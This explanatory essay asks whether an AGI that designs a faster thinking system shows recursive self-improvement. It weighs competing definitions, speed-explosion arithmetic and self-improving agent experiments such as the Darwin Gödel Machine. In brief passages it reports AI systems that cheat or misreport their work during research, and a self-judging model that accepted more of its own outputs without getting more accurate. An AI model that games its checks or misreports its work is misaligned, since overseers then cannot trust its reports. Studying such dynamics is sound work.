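# Would an AGI That Designs Faster Thinking Systems Show Recursive Self-Improvement?

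## The question and the background it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements to AI make the next round of improvements easier, faster or larger. Suppose someone has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including AI research. The AGI studies how thinking systems work, including itself. After some months of original research, it designs a system that thinks faster than it does, and the company that owns the AGI builds the new system. The new system is the AGI's successor, meaning an AI system that an earlier AI system designed or largely helped to design.

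An AGI that designs a faster thinking system has improved on itself once. It is not obvious that one improvement counts as recursive self-improvement, or that building a second system is the same as improving the first. An AGI might also be unable to do the research, because a system that matches skilled people at their work might still fail to find what those people have missed. Researchers also disagree about what would follow if it could. Some expect an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Others expect a useful gain in speed, after which the next gain is harder to find.

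### From an idea to a working model

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long calculation involving billions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers by running the network on enormous amounts of text and other data and changing them slightly after each attempt to improve the next one. AI researchers design the recipe for this process: the layout of the network, the choice of data, the rule for changing the numbers, and the code that coordinates thousands of chips. So an AGI that sets out to design a faster thinker will mostly be writing a new recipe, and it won't know how good the recipe is until somebody has trained a network with it.

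Suppose the AGI finds that its own network does as much calculation for the word "the" as for the last step of a difficult proof. It proposes a network that does less calculation for easy words, an idea that takes almost no computing to come up with. To test it, the AGI trains two small networks that differ only in this change and compares them. If the changed network is just as accurate and does less calculation per word, the AGI repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small network may not help a large one, or may harm it. Such tests before the full-scale training run are often called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI.

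Somebody also has to write the code, which can be hard. A network that does more calculation for some words than for others is awkward to spread over thousands of chips, because some chips sit idle while others are still busy. A design that saves a lot of calculation in theory can therefore save very little time.

Developers then train the full-size model on a large number of chips, which can currently take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They usually train the model further, for example by having it attempt problems in mathematics or programming and reinforcing whatever led to the attempts that pass an automatic check. Next they evaluate it. In this case they would check whether the extra speed has made the model less accurate in ways the small experiments didn't reveal, and whether it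 is safe to use. They put the model to use only after this evaluation. Ideas fail at each of these stages, and the researchers go back and try something else.

The AGI could instead design a better chip, on which the same model would run faster. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately.

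### What the computing power is for

People in the field call computing power "compute" and classify it by use. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, such as the AGI's pairs of small networks. Inference compute runs the finished model each time it gives an answer.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, the generation of synthetic data (training examples that AI models produce) and other development work. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year, based partly on reports of OpenAI's expenses, but Epoch AI has since found that other AI labs also spend more on experiments than on final training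 runs.

Experiment compute can grow even when training compute shrinks, and GPT-5 is a likely example. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

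If the AGI's employer is anything like OpenAI in 2024, most of its research compute will go into finding out which ideas work, and a fairly small part into building the successor. Unlike a human researcher, an AGI also uses inference compute for every hour it spends thinking, so on a fixed stock of chips, a company that runs more AGI researchers has less compute left for their experiments.

The AGI is trying to raise algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a system needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and this year's needs 25, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. The saving can come in training, when the model needs less training to reach the score, or in inference, when the finished model does less computation per answer. The proposal about easy words would mainly save computation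 in inference.

### What "faster" can mean

"Thinks faster" is ambiguous, and a made-up example shows how much the ambiguity matters. Suppose the AGI takes 10 hours to do a typical research task, the company has enough chips to run 1,000 copies at once, and training took 90 days. Extra copies need no extra training, because once a training run has set the numbers in a network, the company can load them onto as many chips as it has. Together, the 1,000 copies finish 2,400 tasks a day.

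Three possible successors have exactly the same abilities as the AGI, but each is ten times better than it in one respect.

| System | Time per task | Copies at once | Tasks per day | Ten tasks, each needing the last one's result | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original AGI | 10 hours | 1,000 | 2,400 | 100 hours | 90 days |
| Successor that answers sooner | 1 hour | 1,000 | 24,000 | 10 hours | 90 days |
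| Successor that runs in more copies | 10 hours | 10,000 | 24,000 | 100 hours | 90 days |
| Successor that needs less training | 10 hours | 1,000 | 2,400 | 100 hours | 9 days |

The faster successor and the successor that runs in more copies do the same amount of work in a day. They are equally useful to the company when the jobs are independent, such as checking 24,000 pieces of code. The faster one has a large advantage when each job depends on the one before. It finishes a line of reasoning with ten such steps in 10 hours. The more numerous successor takes 100 hours, as long as the AGI took, because the 9,000 additional copies can't begin the second step until one copy has finished the first.

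The successor that needs less training is ready sooner, but it doesn't think any faster than the AGI. The company could train ten models in the time one used to take, which would give it ten chances to test a recipe at full size. Or it could train a model with the new recipe for the whole 90 days and see whether the result is more capable.

In practice, one improvement usually has several effects. If researchers get a smaller network to do the work of a larger one, the smaller network will usually cost less to train and answer faster, and more copies of it will fit on the same chips. Companies can also trade some kinds of speed against each other. Having a chip handle more requests together increases the total work it gets through but can delay each answer.

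The natural reading of the hypothetical case is that each successor answers sooner. The example gives none of the three successors an ability that the AGI lacked. With enough time and chips, the AGI could have done all the same work.

### Where the terms come from

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines is about as old as electronic computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, starts its account of rapid machine progress with Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon surpass human powers. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a specific mechanism for this in 1959 and named it in 1965.

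*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which people still cite, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

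Much of the paper is about how brains and machines might represent meaning, and some of its guesses have held up. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess at the principles of later ones because ultraintelligent machines would design them. He expected that computers would probably come to send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain does, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to do a very large number of things in parallel. He was less successful in forecasting the date, as he thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

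Good starts with a more capable machine than the hypothetical case does. His ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual task, including designing machines, while an AGI need only be as good as skilled humans. If the AGI's successor only answers faster, it isn't ultraintelligent in Good's sense either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In a November 1999 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented an earlier term, "seed AI", for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology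 that could supply better hardware. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement".

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" reached a wider audience in December 2008, when Yudkowsky used it as the title of an essay in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The essay uses "recursion" to describe what happens when someone gives an AI the job of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI receives what looks like an ordinary programming task, which is to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories than method X, the one its own memory happens to use. When it finds a better method, it can install the improvement in itself, and from then on it does all its work, including any further work on AI, with a better memory. Yudkowsky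 meant the term narrowly and objected to applying it to the invention of farming, because the humans who invented farming freed some of their descendants to become full-time inventors but did not rewrite their own brains.

Current neural networks fit this picture imperfectly. Their abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set by training, and hardly at all in source code that a human or AI programmer could read and tidy up. An AGI built this way could certainly rewrite the code that runs it, and might well make itself faster by doing so. For deeper changes, it would probably have to train a network again, as human researchers do.

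In 2008 Yudkowsky had to ask readers to imagine an AI more sophisticated than any that existed. The question is now practical because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues note that this was not true even a year earlier. Research staff at those companies also delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, though people still have to step in when the systems cheat, misreport their work or get stuck.

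## What counts as recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave that as the meaning of the term. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and added that Anthropic wasn't there yet. Whether recursive self-improvement was under way at Anthropic that summer therefore depends on the definition.

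### The competing definitions

The loosest definition covers any contribution by AI systems to their own improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, uses the term roughly this way. By this standard recursive self-improvement is already routine, since AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies. But the standard is very broad. Applied to other technologies, it would include almost everything, even blacksmiths making their own hammers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

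A narrower definition requires feedback, meaning that each round of improvements has to help with the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses such a definition, in which AI helps with AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems then help more with the research. People can still do much of the work under this definition.

Favaro and Clark's definition requires the AI to do all the work, from choosing the design to training the model. It doesn't mention speed, so an AGI that spent ten years building a slightly better successor would qualify. A company whose staff became a hundred times as productive with AI help would not, if people still chose what to work on. Favaro and Clark treat the company's situation as a separate scenario, which they think is more likely on current evidence.

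In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, self-improvement is recursive only if the system being improved is also the one making the improvements. Yudkowsky summed up the idea by asking what happens when computers are doing the research, if computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months. Each faster chip would then also make the chip designer faster.

Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they define four other terms and work mainly with one of them, self-sustaining acceleration.

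| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues, paraphrased |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute |
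| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

A process can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. AI might be able to do all the research, yet progress could still slow because ideas become so much harder to find. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They also distinguish automatability from automation, because companies could keep employing human researchers out of habit or because a regulator requires it.

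Their definition of an explosion is strictly mathematical. Suppose AI capabilities, measured on some numerical scale, double in one year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years. Doubling every month never produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time. No physical machine can reach infinity, so a real process could only follow such a curve until it hit some limit. Most people who talk about an intelligence explosion mean something weaker, such as years of progress in months. A burst that made AI a thousand times as efficient in half a year and then stopped would be an explosion only in this weaker sense.

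Recursive self-improvement can also be defined by degrees instead of a single threshold. Researchers in China proposed a five-level scale in September 2026. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead development at the lower levels, while at higher levels AI systems identify their own weaknesses, decide how to address them, and eventually improve how they improve themselves. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper that credits the scale to Duan and colleagues, places its own system at the first three levels and makes no claim to the fifth. It also notes that software researchers now apply "recursive self-improvement" to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory without changing the underlying model.

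### Does the system have to change itself?

A program can rewrite its own code without getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these viruses as its example of the lowest of three levels that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. Systems at the next level, weak recursive self-improvement, get better within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Only systems at the highest level, strong recursive self-improvement, get better at improving themselves.

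A system can also take part in recursive self-improvement without editing itself. Suppose the AGI copies its own network, trains the copy for another month and hands its research over to the copy. People might disagree about whether this is self-modification or building a successor, but the next round of research would go the same way. *From AGI to ASI* explains that the "self" is purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats a single AI rewriting itself as one possible arrangement, since AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can form the loop together.

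A successor seems to fit Yudkowsky's account nearly as well as a rewritten AGI does. His central image is an AI that installs an improvement in itself, which might seem to exclude successors. But his complaint about farming was that it left the inventors' brains as they were, and when a successor with a different network takes over the AGI's research, the system doing the inventing has changed.

### What counts as an improvement?

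*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator, such as a set of tests, a human rater or another AI model. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys describe systems that improve against a fixed measure. It reserves the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the measure, or the process by which they improve, with nothing external holding them to the original measure.

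*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes two cases in which the measure went wrong. In one, a model that judged its own outputs accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same. In the other, a robotics study, one change after another passed the system's tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task.

Speed is easier to check than intelligence. A clock and an accuracy test can show that a new system gives equally good answers in half the time. So speed alone can qualify as an improvement under all of the definitions, though an AGI that spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish won't get much more research done by thinking faster. Whether speed can make up for a missing ability is a separate question.

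### When is an improvement recursive?

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a test for recursive self-improvement, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement. A system can improve repeatedly and still fail this test if its method of improvement never changes. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that the improvement procedure was almost always a fixed program.

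Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a "swap test" that would settle the matter for a particular system. For the AGI, the company would give the original a model to improve and a fixed amount of compute, then give the successor an identical copy of the model and the same compute. It would compare the two resulting models on tests that neither system could use during development. If the successor's model is better, the successor is a better improver. A gain that grew over several generations of such tests would show compounding, which is a stronger claim.

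A better final product isn't enough to show recursive self-improvement, because a fixed researcher would also end up with a better product after enough rounds. Showing it requires comparing earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets, which few studies have done. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 met both conditions.

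### Six hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to cases where they might disagree.

| Case | Any AI contribution | Feedback | Full automation (Favaro and Clark) | The improver is improved (Yudkowsky) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AGI rewrites its inference code once and doubles its speed | Yes | Yes, if it goes on doing AI research | No, it builds no successor | Yes, for one round |
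| An AGI designs a faster system that can't do research | Yes | No | Only on a literal reading | No |
| An AGI designs a faster researcher, which designs another, with shrinking gains | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AIs do all the work | Yes |
| An AGI designs a faster chip that takes years to make | Yes | Yes, years later | No, a chip isn't a successor | Yes, once the AGI runs on it |
| A human team improves AI with the help of AI assistants | Yes | Yes, if better assistants speed up the next round | No | Only in part |
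| A compiler compiles itself | Only if a compiler counts as AI | No, the next round gains nothing | No | Once, and then it stops |

Inference code is the software that runs a trained network. An AGI that doubles the speed of its own inference code has directly changed how it runs, but whether the process is recursive depends on how the company uses the extra speed. If the company uses it to answer customers' questions, the process ends after one improvement.

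The system that can't do research might be a fast speech translator. It fits the literal wording of Favaro and Clark's definition if we call it the AGI's successor. They clearly mean something else, since their essay describes future versions of Claude that Claude continuously improves. The translator could still help indirectly by earning money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their fuller models, where higher economic output pays for more compute and data.

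Suppose the original AGI would need 12 months to design each successor, and a researcher that thinks twice as fast would need half as long. Suppose also that the first successor is 100% faster than the AGI, the second is 50% faster than the first, and the gain keeps halving with each successor.

| Round | Time taken | Gain in speed | Speed afterwards, relative to the AGI | Average growth per month |
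| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 months | 100% | 2.0 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 6 months | 50% | 3.0 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 4 months | 25% | 3.75 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 3.2 months | 12.5% | 4.2 | 3.7% |

Growth speeds up in the second round and slows after that, and no successor exceeds 4.8 times the AGI's speed. The process is still recursive, because each researcher finishes its design sooner than the previous one would have. The feedback definition should use this comparison. If each round had to bring faster growth than the last, the term would apply only to processes that keep accelerating, and we would have no word for feedback that is real but weak. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that acceleration can sustain itself at one time and not at another.

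For the chip, the main issue is delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models recursive self-improvement with an explicit delay between a gain in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. A chip that doubles the AGI's speed but takes three years to arrive is equivalent to a speedup of about 26% a year. By the time the chip arrives, the company may well have retired the AGI that designed it.

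The human team is the case closest to current practice, and people disagree about it the most. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that a researcher named Yang doesn't yet consider AI-written code at AI companies genuine recursive self-improvement, partly because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process. Under the feedback definition, the answer depends on whether this year's assistants make next year's arrive sooner. On Yudkowsky's account, the answer is mixed because the assistants change but the people directing them don't.

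A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so a compiler can translate itself. If it is good at producing fast code, the new copy will run faster than the old one. But the new copy follows the same rules, so when it translates the same source code again it produces the same instructions, and the gain stops after one round. Further gains require a better way to translate, which the compiler cannot produce.

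### Two real systems

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests changes instead and keeps an archive of the results. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this code, but the language model stays frozen.

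The program ran for 80 iterations. In each, it picked an agent from the archive, favoring those that scored well and had few descendants. The chosen agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The program then tested the new agent on programming problems and kept it if it could still edit code. The new features included better editing tools and a way to review candidate solutions. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

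Newer models have since come close to the maximum on SWE-bench, so the scores now matter less than one of the control experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, however good its descendants became, and it did worse than the full version, which let improved agents make modifications. That is evidence of feedback, though weaker than a swap test would provide. As a run goes on, the two versions end up modifying different agents, so part of the gap could come from starting with better agents rather than from greater skill at modifying them.

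The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the feedback definition, although Zhang and colleagues fixed the tests, the model and the rule for choosing parents. It doesn't meet Favaro and Clark's definition, because it never trained a model. It partly meets Yudkowsky's, because the agent edits itself, but most of its thinking happens inside a model it can't change. A later system, Hyperagents, could also edit the procedure it used to modify itself. The results of such work are mixed. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatically rewriting an agent's surrounding code didn't consistently beat giving the model more computation per problem when the budgets were equal.

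Shi, He and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *A-Evolve-Training*. Their system at Amazon changed a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but left the AI agents doing the research unchanged. The agents trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model to score well in a public contest of logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents began with the same training code, which people had written and checked. One agent served as a baseline to measure how much scores vary by chance, and seven tried different changes to the data or the training. Other agents then summarized the results and rewrote the search policy, which lists what to try next and what to stop trying. People didn't intervene between the initial setup and the final submission.

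The contest score rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and then 0.86, which put the system 8th among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87. In the third round, the agents raised the score on the system's own practice test from 0.84 to 0.93, but the contest score barely moved. The system then looked for changes that might lower the practice score and raise the contest score. In the fourth round, the practice score fell to 0.89 and the contest score rose by 0.01. Shi and colleagues regard this change of strategy as their most important result. It is interesting, but it comes from a single campaign, and a gain of 0.01 is too small to show that the new strategy was much better.

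Only the search policy and a log of findings carried over from round to round. The retrained model never joined the research, and a better puzzle-solver might not have been a better researcher anyway. Because feedback came through the search policy but not the model, the loop is mostly open on Yudkowsky's account. Shi and colleagues automated one stage of development for a model that Nvidia had already built, which is well short of what Favaro and Clark require. They don't claim otherwise. They say that any system that deserves to be called recursively self-improving must eventually be able to carry out this stage on a leading model by itself, and that theirs has now done so once.

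### Whose self is it?

Both systems depended on people for their goals, tests, starting code and chips. Critics cite this kind of dependence as a reason to doubt the whole idea of recursive self-improvement. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is. An improvement loop needs a source for the signal that distinguishes better changes from worse ones. In Salvaggio's view, a current model can't generate signals of the same quality for every layer of its own architecture. Many copies of one model also lack variety, so a sealed loop of them may feed back on itself like a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker.

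Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that nothing can recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. He added that computer systems have been refining themselves in response to feedback for decades. On this view, an AI company improves as a whole, including its staff, data and machines, and calling the company the AI's "self" credits the AI with other people's work.

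This seems right as a point about credit, but it doesn't remove the feedback. If better AI lets a company finish its next model in six months instead of twelve, progress speeds up by the same amount whether or not the AI owns the chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* accordingly models the entire research system rather than an isolated agent. Bentley's condition is also stricter than the standards people apply elsewhere. Better telescopes help astronomers work out what the next telescope should look for, even though astronomers don't make all their own glass.

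But if the "self" includes factories and people, the loop can't run faster than they allow, and it no longer resembles a program that rewrites itself overnight. Hanson made a similar argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He said that economists already assume every kind of product can improve, and that the real dispute was over how easy it is to improve the parts of a mind and how much those improvements would add. Defining "self" can't settle that dispute, because it is about quantities.

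Favaro and Clark's definition also has a practical difficulty. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the five-level proposal describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. It may therefore be hard to date full automation, even if the concept is clear.

### The AGI that designs a faster thinker

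Under the loosest definition, an AGI shows recursive self-improvement if it contributes anything useful to the design of a faster thinking system, which present-day AI systems already do.

Under the feedback definition, an AGI that designs a faster successor shows recursive self-improvement only if the successor takes part in AI research and the research goes better than it would have with the original AGI. One such round would be a small case of recursive self-improvement, even if the next gain were smaller. If a company used the successor only for customer service, there would be no recursion unless the benefits fed back into research.

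Whether an AGI meets Favaro and Clark's definition depends on who did the work. An AGI that chose the design, ran the experiments and trained the new system would qualify. Even a brilliant design would not be enough if human engineers did the rest.

On Yudkowsky's account, the AGI shows recursive self-improvement once its successor takes over redesigning AI, or once the AGI rebuilds itself using the new design and continues the redesign work. In either case, the system doing the research then thinks differently from the one that did it before.

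In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a successor that joins the research creates a feedback loop. If the AGI costs no more than the human researchers it matches, AI research is also automatable. Neither condition is enough to imply self-sustaining acceleration, let alone an explosion. For acceleration to sustain itself, each gain in speed would have to lead to the next quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

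## Thinking faster and thinking better

A speed explosion is a runaway increase in how fast machines think. The AGI's faster successor could begin one by designing an even faster system, which then designs another. The systems' capability, meaning the range of tasks they can do at all, could stay the same while the time they take per task falls toward zero.

### A series that adds up to four years

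Yudkowsky set out the usual argument for a speed explosion in 1996, in a passage that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Then AI researchers, who run on those computers and think as fast as people do, take over the work. Their first doubling also takes two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the two years of thinking needed for the next doubling take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next one three months.

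2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the remaining distance to four years, so the total gets arbitrarily close to four years but never passes it. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as fast as at the start. The tenth doubling takes 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes. The researchers would not feel hurried, since twenty doublings would take forty years of steady work as they experience it.

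Hutter credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, but Solomonoff's version rests on having more researchers, where Yudkowsky's rests on having faster ones. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only the human community of computer scientists is working on it, and that twice as many computer scientists would halve it in two. Someone then spends a fixed sum every year on artificial computer scientists. They make computing cheaper, so the same sum buys more of them the next year. If c is the size of the whole community (1 for the humans alone), x is the computing power a dollar buys (1 at the start) and R is the yearly spending, then

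dc/dt = R·x  and  d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

where 0.173 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by four years. With R = 1, a year's budget buys the equivalent of the entire human community at the starting price, and Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. A tenth of that budget puts the infinity at 11 years, and a hundredth puts it at 21.5.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid before that point. He was least confident in the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

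### What the series assumes

Yudkowsky's series holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought, the researchers never wait for anything outside the computer, and they think twice as fast whenever computers become twice as fast. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the series | First four doublings, in years | When speed becomes infinite |
| --- | --- | --- |
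| None | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | After 4 years |
| Each doubling takes 50% more thought than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | After 8 years |
| Each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| Each doubling also includes a three-month wait | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.5 | Never |
| Doubling computer speed makes the researchers only 41% faster | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 | After 6.8 years |

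The argument still holds if each doubling in speed is moderately harder than the last, though speed then takes longer to become infinite. It fails if the thought required grows as fast as the speed of thinking. A fixed wait for a factory or an experiment, however short, also prevents infinite speed, but it doesn't rule out very fast progress. The process with the three-month wait would settle down to almost four doublings a year, so speed would still grow nearly sixteenfold every year.

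Human engineers don't get the full benefit of faster computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post, Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's chip designers would slow down if they had to use ten-year-old computers. He strongly doubted that progress would fall back to its level of ten years earlier. The engineers do most of their thinking in their heads, and the speed of that thinking doesn't depend on their computers. AIs doing research would gain much more from faster computers, because all of their thinking runs on them.

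The series is about faster computers, but the AGI in the hypothetical case improves the program. A faster chip speeds up everything that runs on it, including the experiments. If the successor answers sooner because its network needs less computation, its experiments may take as long as before.

### Would a faster society notice?

Hutter asks what a speed explosion would be like from the inside. He considers a society of simulated people in a simulated world, all running on one computer. If the computer's speed doubles, the people think twice as fast, but their clocks also tick twice as fast and a dropped cup hits the floor in half the time, so they cannot detect the change. If they have a window onto the real world, they will see it slow down, and the people there will seem slower but no less intelligent.

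If the speed keeps rising as in Yudkowsky's series, the simulated people could live through an endless future in four of our years. According to Hutter, they might still never experience an intelligence explosion. Outside observers wouldn't see one either, since they would soon lose track of what was going on.

An agent that thinks faster in an unchanged world has more time to reflect on each observation and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects this benefit has a limit, because there may be only so much to conclude from a given amount of information. If the world speeds up and the agent doesn't, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think it over.

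The AGI's successor would think faster in a world that hadn't sped up. If it thought ten times as fast, it would notice the difference, because a 90-day training run would feel to it like two and a half years. Its employer would also notice more work getting done each week. So Hutter's simulated society shows that speed matters only relative to something else, rather than that speed is useless. That something could be a deadline, a competitor or the weather.

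Hutter's other examples distinguish speed from ability more clearly. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and a player who thinks a million times as fast can't improve on it. Hutter also remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge mentioned the far-fetched possibility of a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware, which would be as able as a person but "literally slow".

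Hutter doesn't claim that the boundary between thinking faster and thinking better is sharp. Many programs give better answers with more computation, so running them faster improves the decisions they make by a given deadline. Chess programs are an example, though the gains can be modest. Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, pointed out on its blog that computing capacity and chess algorithms both improved exponentially over more than 30 years, while the ratings of chess programs rose linearly. One reason is that a program that examines every continuation has to look at roughly 30 times as many positions for each additional move it looks ahead, so making it a thousand times as fast lets it look about two moves further.

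But a straight line on the chess rating scale doesn't necessarily mean slow progress. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, or odds of 1.8 to 1, while an advantage of 1,000 points means odds of about 300 to 1. Progress that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in odds. Hutter makes a similar point. If a perfect chess program has intelligence 1, a program that approaches it gains less and less on that scale, but on the scale 1/(1 − I), where I is the program's intelligence, its score goes to infinity, though nobody would call that an intelligence explosion. Claims about exploding intelligence are hard to make precise because intelligence, unlike speed, has no natural unit.

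### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any current system. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Quality superintelligence* describes the third form as "at least as fast as the typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent".

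Making one mind faster helps more than adding minds when each step of a task depends on the one before, as in the faster successor's ten-step line of reasoning. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, points out that a group also loses some effort to communication. A group benefits from varied knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could perhaps take different approaches at different times.

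Solomonoff thought the loss from communication was large enough to affect his forecast. In an afterthought to his 1985 article, he wrote that it is better to have two experts in the same head than two in the same room, because people can pass each other only a little of what they know. A machine with many times the capacity of one person might therefore do more science than the same capacity divided among separate researchers.

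Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence could eventually do the same things, though they differ in what they can do directly, because each could create the others. A speed superintelligence could spend its extra time working out how to build a mind of higher quality. If that is right, a speed explosion would lead to an intelligence explosion in the stronger sense. But this argument assumes that a fast but otherwise ordinary mind can discover how to design a better one.

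### A thousand years for a mediocre researcher

Suppose a mediocre AI researcher gets a thousand years to work alone. She doesn't age, forget or get bored, and she has a good library and a computer for small experiments. A machine that thought exactly as she does, a thousand times as fast, would do the same thinking in one year. Would either match a brilliant researcher?

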